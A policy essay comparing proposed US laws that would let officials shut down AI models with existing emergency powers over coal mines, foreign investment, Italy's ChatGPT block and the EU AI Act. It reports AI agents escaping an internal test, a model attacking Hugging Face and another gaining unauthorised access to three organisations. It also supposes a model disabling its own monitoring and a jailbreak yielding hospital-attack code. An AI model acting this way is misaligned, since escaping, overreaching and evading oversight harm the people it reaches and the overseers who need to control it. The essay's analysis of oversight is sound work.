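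Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and a discussion draft was out by early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before release and before staff could use them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

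SAFE AI would also let CAISI regulate the speed of AI development by making companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into building them. CAISI could require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs such as computing power would be fairly easy to check, but companies could partly escape it by finding better methods. Suppose CAISI let a developer double its training computation each year. If the developer's methods also became three times as efficient in a year, the effect would be the same as using six times the computation with the old methods. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not agree on how to measure them.

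Anthropic's bill is much narrower. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and The Next Web summarised it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The leaked text would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

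This is a much higher bar than Amodei proposed in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block any model that failed high safety standards. A model could fail a biological weapons test without posing a danger that a judge would consider imminent.

The table compares the four designs. For the FRONTIER Act, it uses the July text unless an entry mentions the revision. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

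| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary | A court, at the government's request |
| **What triggers action** | A plan to release an advanced model | An imminent catastrophic risk | An unacceptably dangerous model, or a serious and immediate danger | An imminent catastrophic risk |
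| **Who must prove what** | The developer must obtain approval | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The model must meet government standards | The government must convince the court |
| **When a court can act** | After the regulator | After a final order | After the Secretary | Before any block |
| **If the regulator misses its deadline** | – | The provisional order lapses | – | The model stays available |
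| **How long a block lasts** | Until the regulator approves the model | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | – | – |
| **Effect on state law** | Leaves stronger laws in place | July text overrides some laws; revision leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger laws in place | Overrides some laws |

### One disputed jailbreak under four bills

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model on June 1. On June 4, an outside security firm reports a jailbreak that gets the model to write programs for attacking hospital computers. The developer replies that the programs are crude and that free hacking tools can already produce them.

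Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order that same day. The security firm's report alone could be enough evidence if the Secretary thought it showed a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Secretary would normally have to let the developer respond first, but the bill does not specify how much time the developer gets. An official might argue that 90 minutes, the time Anthropic got in June, was enough.

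The developer would have until June 14 to ask for a hearing. If it waited until then, the Secretary would have until July 14 to decide. The provisional order would lapse on July 19 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one, which could last until October 17. So the developer might wait more than six weeks before it could ask a judge to weigh the evidence. Its argument about free hacking tools would be strong at the hearing, because the bill excludes information that people can easily get from sources other than AI.

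Fixing the jailbreak would probably be quicker than successfully challenging the order. If the developer added a new filter on June 10 and applied that day to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have to answer by June 24. The Secretary would have to lift the order if the developer had met the conditions stated in it.

Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would have approved the model before June 1 and would already have an evaluator's test results. It could ask the evaluator to try the new jailbreak and compare the results, and the developer could cite the approval in its defence. But the regulator would be judging its own earlier decision. It might play down the jailbreak to avoid admitting a mistake, or overreact because its name was on the approval. Congress would have to make sure the developer could install an improved filter without waiting for a second approval.

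SAFE AI would probably provide the best evidence quickly. Government evaluators working at the company could try to reproduce the jailbreak on June 4, using the company's own systems, and compare the results with what free tools can do. The Commerce Secretary could then use an emergency power, which Jacobs says is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process", so the developer should get a chance to reply. Its protection would depend on the deadlines and the burden of proof.

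The law's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If the evaluators were also delayed, the Secretary could shut down a model before anyone was in place to check the report.

Under Anthropic's bill, the model would stay online while the government prepared its case, and the developer could normally dispute the evidence before losing anything. A judge would ask whether the jailbreak gave attackers something new. If free tools could produce the same programs, the government would probably lose. It would probably have lost in June 2026 too, if its only evidence against Fable 5 was what is now public.

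Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. If Anthropic's bill allowed such orders, the government could take the model offline on June 4 and argue the full case within two weeks. Otherwise, attackers might use the jailbreak while the lawyers prepared their case.

### A secretary, a commission or a judge

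All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare put the regulator in the Commerce Department. Using a department has advantages, because a secretary can decide within hours and read classified intelligence, and voters know which president to blame for a bad decision. But Commerce issued the unexplained order of June 12, and the president can dismiss a secretary who refuses to punish a critic.

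The July FRONTIER Act does little to reduce this risk inside the department. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote, which makes that official unlikely to be much of a check. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to establish the office, which first appears in a one-sentence definition.

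Congress could create an independent commission instead. The usual model is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, it has five commissioners who serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them may belong to the same party, and the president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A president who wanted such a commission to shut down a critic's model would need three commissioners to agree, and could not lawfully dismiss them for refusing.

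The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but *Trump v. Slaughter* put it in doubt. In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. She sued, and a lower court ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case, with three justices dissenting. When it heard arguments that December, most justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

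The administration argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. This argument would easily apply to an AI commission, because ordering a company to switch off its product is plainly an executive act. Slaughter's side replied that Congress has created independent commissions for more than a century, and that the Constitution lets Congress decide how to structure them. The Court had separately suggested in May 2025 that the Federal Reserve, the central bank, was a special case because of its unusual structure and history. A new AI regulator could hardly claim the same history.

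Whatever the reach of the final ruling, Congress would be unwise to rely on a commission that protects developers only if the president cannot dismiss its members. A commission would still have some advantages if he could, because several people would have to vote and a member who disagreed could publish a dissent before being dismissed. But the rule on party balance would do little by itself, because it limits how many commissioners can come from one party without forcing the president to fill the other seats. After Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in 2025, only Republicans were left.

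Federal judges are much better protected, because they hold office for life and the president cannot dismiss them. They can also make both sides produce their evidence. But they know less about AI than a specialist agency, and they often defer to the government on national security, as the Washington appeals court did over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Besides independence, a court therefore needs a clear legal standard and a technical assessment from someone other than the official who wants the model stopped.

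A law could combine a secretary's speed with a judge's independence by letting the Secretary suspend a model for, say, five days but requiring a court's approval for anything longer. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had to justify the June 12 order to a judge by June 17. An unjustified shutdown would still be possible, but customers would lose service for days rather than weeks. The rule would also remove one of the July FRONTIER Act's main weaknesses, the 45 days without ordinary court review.

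### Delay, overreach and late proof

The main objection to the MONITOR Act is that safe models would have to wait along with dangerous ones. How long they waited would depend heavily on staffing. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year, each review takes one team six weeks, and the regulator has two teams working 50 weeks a year. The teams could finish about 17 reviews a year, so the queue would grow by just over three models a year. After three years, ten models would be waiting, and a new one would wait about 30 weeks for its review to begin. A third team would clear the queue, if the regulator or its private evaluators could staff it.

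A law that treated no response from the regulator as approval would prevent such queues, but it could let some models reach the public untested. The Institute for Security and Technology gave this warning about OpenAI's blueprint.

In his September essay, Schiff argues that Congress failed by letting technology companies regulate themselves over social media and "cannot fail here". In his announcement of the bill, carried by Targeted News Service, he said it targets the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. His argument is a good reason to regulate the strongest models, but it does not show that every one of them needs a licence. Supporters can add that a public licensing system with deadlines might be faster and fairer than the administration's informal reviews.

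Critics who fear abuse can object that, under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would issue an order and then decide whether the evidence supported it. The sponsors can fairly reply that under the July text the Secretary bears the burden of proof, every order expires, and Congress receives each one within three days. But sending an order to Congress does not by itself overturn it, and the public would see only final orders, not provisional ones.

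People who are more worried about dangerous models have the opposite complaint, that the emergency power covers only very large disasters. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the government would hear about many incidents it could do little to stop. A model that escaped and caused $10 million in damage would trigger a report, but the Secretary could suspend the model only after finding a risk of far greater harm. The sponsors intended a limited law. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, calls it "a targeted bill" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The revised version answers part of the complaint by letting states adopt stronger rules, but it gives up binding federal standards.

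The SAFE AI Act would give officials the most influence over a company's daily work. Testers who see unreleased models could leak secrets, and officials could use limits on growth to favour one developer. If CAISI let one company double its computing power but held a rival to a 50% increase, the rival would fall behind even if nobody blocked its models. Jacobs replies that no industry "gets to police itself", and that the bill has to adapt as AI changes. Both points are reasonable, but flexible rules give officials more chances to treat companies differently. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the same limits for developers with similar models and making CAISI publish its reasons for any exception.

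Hashim and colleagues are more worried that the bill would start too slowly. Eighteen months is a long time when developers release several generations of models a year. Beyer says Congress must act swiftly but also "get it right", and the sponsors are still asking experts for changes. The sponsors could let the parts that need the least preparation, such as access for government testers who already work at CAISI, take effect before all the safety standards are written.

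Anthropic's bill would best protect developers from a hasty official, but the proof it requires might come too late. Suppose testers find that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and nobody knows whether anyone has tried. The government could show that the model was dangerous, but not that an attack was close. A judge who read "imminent" strictly would have to leave the model online until there was evidence of a plot, and by then the plotters might already have the instructions.

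Amodei wants strong protections because governments can also misuse power over AI, but a court can protect developers without requiring proof that disaster is close. Congress could let a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss, block a model if the government proved that the model had a specified dangerous ability and that its safeguards did not work.

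## How existing regulators are kept from arbitrary shutdowns

Governments already have powers to stop other risky activities at short notice, and courts have had decades to work out how officials must treat a business they shut down. Four of these powers are useful comparisons for AI. American officials use one for coal mines and another for foreign investment. Italy used a third to restrict ChatGPT in 2023, and the EU's AI Act created the fourth for AI models.

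| | US coal mines | Foreign investment in the US | Data protection in Italy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A broken rule that creates an immediate danger | A foreign owner who might threaten national security | Unlawful use of personal data | A breach of the Act, or a serious risk across the EU |
| **Who decides** | A federal inspector | The president, after a committee of agencies investigates | The regulator's board, or its president alone in an emergency | The European Commission |
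| **Speed** | Immediate | Months, though the committee can impose interim measures sooner | Immediate | Normally at least 10 working days to reply first, but faster in an emergency |
| **Later review** | An answer within 5 days, a hearing within 30, then a court | A court can check the procedure but not the president's judgement | The full board, then a court | The EU's courts |
| **Real use** | Three orders against one company, all overturned | Wind farms in Oregon, 2012 | ChatGPT, 2023 | Requests for information, 2026 |

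### Stopping a mine first and hearing the company soon after

In 1972, a dam holding back coal-mine waste collapsed near Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The flood killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless. To prevent such disasters, Congress passed a law in 1977 that lets federal inspectors close a surface coal mine immediately.

An inspector can order a mine to stop work immediately only after finding that it is breaking the law or its permit, and that the violation puts the public in immediate danger or threatens significant, imminent harm to the environment. For a less serious violation, the company gets a reasonable time to fix the problem and has to stop work only if it misses the deadline.

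The legal test is whether a rational person would stay exposed to a public danger for as long as the repair would take. If engineers need ten days to mend a cracked dam, the inspector has to judge whether a rational person would live below it for those ten days. An AI regulator could apply much the same test to a jailbreak. A flaw that the developer can fix by tomorrow may not justify a shutdown, but the same flaw might if the fix would take two months.

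A mining company can immediately ask the Secretary of the Interior for temporary relief from a shutdown order, and the Secretary must answer within five days. If the Secretary refuses, the company can go to court. The order also expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at the mine, or close enough for people to inspect it during the hearing. The company can then ask for a full administrative hearing and, if it loses, appeal to a court.

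Coal companies in Virginia challenged the law. A trial judge found that inspectors had issued three immediate orders against one company, which lost a lot of money before it got all three overturned. The judge barred inspectors from issuing any more until Congress made the criteria more objective, and said the Secretary would have to answer requests for relief within 24 hours.

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this part of the ruling. Due process usually entitles a company to some kind of hearing before the government takes valuable property. But the Court held that officials may act first in an emergency if the criteria are specific enough and a prompt hearing follows. It saw no proof that five days was too slow, and it treated the three overturned orders as a sign that the appeals worked.

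That is a reasonable way to judge a whole system, but the company still didn't recover its money. The companies had also challenged the law as a whole, so the Court decided only that the procedure could be fair and left room to challenge particular orders. It added that "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might change the result, but three overturned orders were far from enough to prove one.

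This last protection would do little for AI developers. Inspectors visit many mines, so a pattern of bad orders could show up fairly quickly. An AI regulator watching about five frontier developers might issue one order a year. If it took ten bad orders to prove a pattern, that would take at least a decade.

### How soon the hearing has to come

*Hodel* requires a prompt hearing but doesn't establish how soon it must be held in other fields. American courts usually decide such questions with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976).

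Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972, officials decided that he was no longer disabled and stopped paying him without holding a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that he could wait for a hearing until after the payments stopped. It weighed three things:

1. **The private interest.** How much does the person lose, and for how long?
2. **The risk of error.** How likely is the existing procedure to produce a wrong decision, and how much would an extra safeguard help?
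3. **The public interest.** What is the government trying to achieve, and what would the safeguard cost it?

Eldridge's loss was serious because a decision after a hearing could take more than a year, but he would get all his missed payments if he won. Officials had told him their reasons in advance, given him access to his file and let him reply in writing. The officials relied mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court thought a reviewer could usually judge on paper. In welfare cases, the Court said, the result might instead depend on whether a witness was telling the truth.

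Some evidence about an AI model, such as a test in which it breaks into a practice network, is a bit like an X-ray because a second expert can examine or repeat it. Other disputes, such as whether a company refused to fix a flaw, depend on whom you believe, so they call for witnesses. The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline involved both kinds of dispute, and officials gave the company less process beforehand than Eldridge got.

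A developer also has more to lose from delay than Eldridge did in one respect, because it has no automatic right to back pay. If customers leave during a wrongful suspension, winning the appeal won't bring them back.

To see how the length of a suspension changes the balance, suppose a model earns $10 million a day and, if it is dangerous, does $10 million of harm each day it stays online. Suppose also that officials are wrong in 30% of cases, and that a three-day hearing would catch two-thirds of those mistakes without clearing any dangerous models. The table shows the average effect per order, compared with no hearing.

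| When the hearing takes place | Three-day suspension | Three-month suspension |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the model goes offline** | Saves the developer $6 million, but exposes the public to $21 million of harm | Saves the developer $180 million, but exposes the public to $21 million of harm |
| **In the first three days offline** | Saves nothing, because the suspension is already over | Saves the developer $174 million, with no extra harm to the public |

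A hearing before a three-day suspension does more harm than good because it would take as long as the suspension, and a dangerous model would keep running in the meantime. For a three-month suspension, a hearing is worthwhile and is best held just after the model goes offline. If the decision came on day 40, the latest the July FRONTIER Act would allow, the saving from the hearing would fall to $100 million.

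Judges don't do these calculations and would dispute every number, but one conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. The more dangerous officials think a model is, the stronger their case for shutting it down before a hearing. Since the model stays offline during the hearing, they have no safety reason to delay it. Officials who say a danger is too urgent to wait for a hearing should be ready to explain that danger within days.

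An official could also issue consecutive three-day orders, and ten of them would keep a model offline for a month. A rule that lets officials act first therefore needs to bar them from repeating an order on the same facts, as the July FRONTIER Act would for provisional orders.

### What officials have to show the company

A prompt hearing achieves little if the company doesn't know what it is accused of. The main American case on this concerns national security, where officials have the best reasons for secrecy.

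In March 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon near a US Navy training area. Ralls waited until June to tell the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews such purchases. Less than a month later, the committee ordered Ralls to stop building. In September, President Barack Obama decided that the purchase threatened national security and ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

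Ralls could send CFIUS its arguments, but nobody had told it what the government was worried about. A trial judge thought the chance to submit arguments was enough and found that the balance of interests weighed "overwhelmingly in favor of the government", according to the law firm Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to Due Process Protections*.

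The appeals court in Washington disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S* (2014). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in 2026 when the same court ruled against Anthropic, wrote the opinion. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) lists the three things that the court said the government owed Ralls at a minimum:

- notice of the action it planned to take
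- access to the evidence it relied on
- a chance to rebut that evidence

The court wrote that Ralls never had a chance "to tailor its submission to the [government's] concerns". A developer ordered to withdraw a model without details of the flaw could make the same complaint. It might spend a week proving that its filters block bioweapons questions when officials were worried about hacking.

*Ralls* applied these rules even to the president's own national-security decision, so a cabinet secretary who issues a shutdown order could hardly claim to owe a company less. But the government could still withhold classified evidence, and, as JD Supra notes, Ralls won only the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, not to challenge the final decision. If the evidence against a model came entirely from the National Security Agency's classified tests, its developer might learn very little.

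The ruling also relied on Ralls already owning the wind farms, which gave it property for the Constitution to protect. A developer with a model on the market is in a similar position, but one still waiting for a licence is in a weaker position because it has never had the permission it is asking for. Developers may therefore have less constitutional protection under a licensing law than under a law that allows releases but lets officials withdraw a model. If Congress wants officials to explain why they refuse to approve a model, it should require that in the statute.

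Ralls also waited almost 22 months for this ruling, which was a long time for a wind farm and would be far too long for a frontier model. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the president's evidence was sound.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, four months after its release and ten days after a data breach. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone under an emergency rule. The order would lapse unless the full board ratified it at its next possible meeting, within 30 days at most. The board ratified it on April 8.

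The order was about privacy. According to Mondaq, the authority said that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their personal data to train its models and had no adequate legal basis for that use. The authority also objected that ChatGPT did not check users' ages, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023).

Stanzione temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT there. Like the export order against Anthropic, his order had the effect of a shutdown without directly requiring one. But the Italian order applied to people in Italy whatever their nationality, so OpenAI could comply without blocking users in other countries.

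OpenAI had 20 days to reply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but replied much sooner. It offered to meet on April 3, held a video call with the regulator's board on April 5 and sent written answers over the next two days.

On April 11, the authority published what OpenAI would have to do, in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). There were nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by April 30, and the authority would lift the restriction as soon as it did:

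- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training
- offer people in Italy a way to object to that use
- let them correct false information about themselves, or have it erased
- show the notice to users before they signed up or returned
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- let users object to training on their own conversations, if it relied on "legitimate interest" for this
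- ask users their age and keep out those who said they were under 18

The other two requirements had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for verifying users' ages by May 31. The decision also included instructions for appealing to a court.

On April 28, the authority announced that it was letting ChatGPT return after OpenAI had met several of the conditions (IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*). The service had been unavailable for about four weeks. Publishing the list of conditions helped a great deal, because OpenAI's engineers and lawyers knew what they had to build and could tell when they had finished. A developer under an order that lasts "until further notice" has to guess at both.

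It is more doubtful that the situation was an emergency. A post on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, complained that the order didn't explain why Stanzione could not wait for the board. ChatGPT had been public for months, and a missing privacy notice will rarely do irreparable harm in a week. The breach gave him some reason to hurry, but several of the conditions had nothing to do with it. Once officials have used emergency powers to take a service offline, they are often tempted to ask for improvements that would never have justified the shutdown.

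The authority kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign. One alleged violation was that OpenAI had not run an earlier campaign that the authority had required in April 2023.

OpenAI appealed to Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026). In March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, it annulled the decision because the wrong country's regulator had made it. Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its only European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court said the Italian authority should then have handed the case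 to Ireland, even though the alleged violations happened before that recognition.

The court therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) uses the phrase "One Fine, Zero Survivors" to sum up Europe's enforcement of its data protection law against generative AI.

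OpenAI's appeal was about the fine, so the court did not rule on the four-week block either. Its annulment of the fine does not show that the block was illegal, because Stanzione imposed the block before any Irish regulator had the lead. But no court reviewed the block, which was the quicker and more drastic measure, and even the fine took years to reach a judge. Like Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI found it quicker to satisfy the regulator than to fight. A law that relies on companies to sue will leave many questionable orders untested, so someone other than the official who issued an emergency order should review it automatically. Italy's board did this after nine days, but its members were reviewing their own president's order.

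### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act avoids a repeat of the Italian dispute by putting one body, the European Commission, in charge of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that these enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The EU had been working to delay other parts of the Act, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

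The Commission has four main tools, with different safeguards:

1. **Talks.** It usually starts with informal technical discussions, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice".
2. **Requests for information (Article 91).** A formal request has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants and set a deadline.
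3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's information is not enough or it needs to investigate a serious risk. It must consult a board of national representatives first and give reasons when it asks for access.
4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding and accept as a solution.

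Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights that EU law gives makers of other products. The Commission must state its exact reasons and tell the company how to appeal. Before acting, it must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This is close to the compromise in *Hodel*, although the EU rule sets no fixed deadline for the later hearing.

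Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. Withdrawing the model is far more drastic, yet the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, so judges would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal. But a developer would have to go to court to find out, and its model would normally stay off the market in the meantime. The article also sets no end date for restrictions.

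The Act describes these measures as "requests", but a company that refuses one can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The AI Office began using its weaker powers within three weeks of the start of enforcement, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters who had asked about OpenAI's agents that the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

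In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked companies about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received the requests. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office thought these were not enough.

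Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The Commission's best argument that the Act applies is probably Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with serious risks from a model's development as well as its use. That argument is stronger for a model that later goes on sale in Europe than for one that is never released.

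As of early December, there was no public report of the Commission formally restricting, withdrawing or recalling a general-purpose model. The Act's procedure is promising but untested in an emergency, and the AI Office may struggle to use it. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With too few testers, the office might act too late or rely on evidence from a rival company.

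### When the inspector can't see the hazard

An inspector who finds a cracked dam at a mine can photograph it, and the mine's owner can bring an engineer to examine it. But a dangerous ability in an AI model may appear only with a particular prompt or in one attempt out of ten, and its importance may depend on what other models can already do. Written reasons are therefore even more important for AI than for mining, and they need more detail. An order should give the developer enough information to reproduce the problem, such as the exact prompts, the model version and how often the attack worked.

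Officials can reasonably refuse to publish details that would be dangerous if they spread, but that danger is usually a poor reason to keep them from the developer, which already has the model and probably has to fix it. Secrecy is easier to justify if the evidence would expose a spy or an intercepted message. In that case, a developer could still get more than *Ralls* guarantees if officials showed the evidence to company staff or lawyers with security clearances, or if a judge asked a cleared expert to examine it.

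A suspended model could also get a hearing fairly similar to the public one at the mine. An independent tester could try the disputed attack on the suspended model and on rival models while both sides watch. Any parts that would help an attacker could be closed to the public. Government testers in Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability in about a week, so 30 days should usually be enough for a dispute about hacking.

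A fixed deadline may not give officials enough time if they suspect that a model is hiding its aims. No test can yet rule that out, and another month might not settle the question. Under the mining law, a shutdown order expires and the mine reopens if officials don't hold a hearing in time. A strict version of that rule for AI would put a possibly dangerous model back online because researchers hadn't settled the question in time. But with no deadline at all, the model could stay offline forever because nobody could prove it safe. A sensible compromise would be to let officials renew the order only if a judge agreed that they had specific evidence for their suspicion, such as the model having disabled its own monitoring.

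The requirement that a mine have broken a rule would only partly work for AI. It protects companies well, because an inspector who dislikes a mine's owner still has to find a violation. An AI regulator could easily check whether a developer had skipped a required test or ignored its own safety plan. But a developer might follow every rule and still release a model with a danger that nobody had foreseen. The law would need to allow shutdowns in such cases too, but require stronger proof because no rule was broken.

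AI differs most from mining in how many people an order affects. Closing a mine mostly hurts its owner, workers and customers, while a single order to an AI developer can cut off hundreds of millions of people. The *Mathews* test can account for this, since the public interest includes the public's interest in keeping a useful service. But the official at a hearing mostly hears from the company and the government, and a company trying to repair relations with its regulator may not mention how badly the order is hurting its customers. A law could let hospitals, software companies and other major users submit evidence within the first few days, and require the official to respond to it.

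Most of these protections also assume that officials are honest. In *Mathews*, the Court gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgement of the people running the benefits programme. That is reasonable for thousands of routine decisions that rely on doctors' reports, but less so when a cabinet secretary makes a single decision about a company that has just criticised the president. Notice, evidence and a quick hearing would make a dishonest order much easier to expose, but the person who hears the case has to be free to overturn the order.
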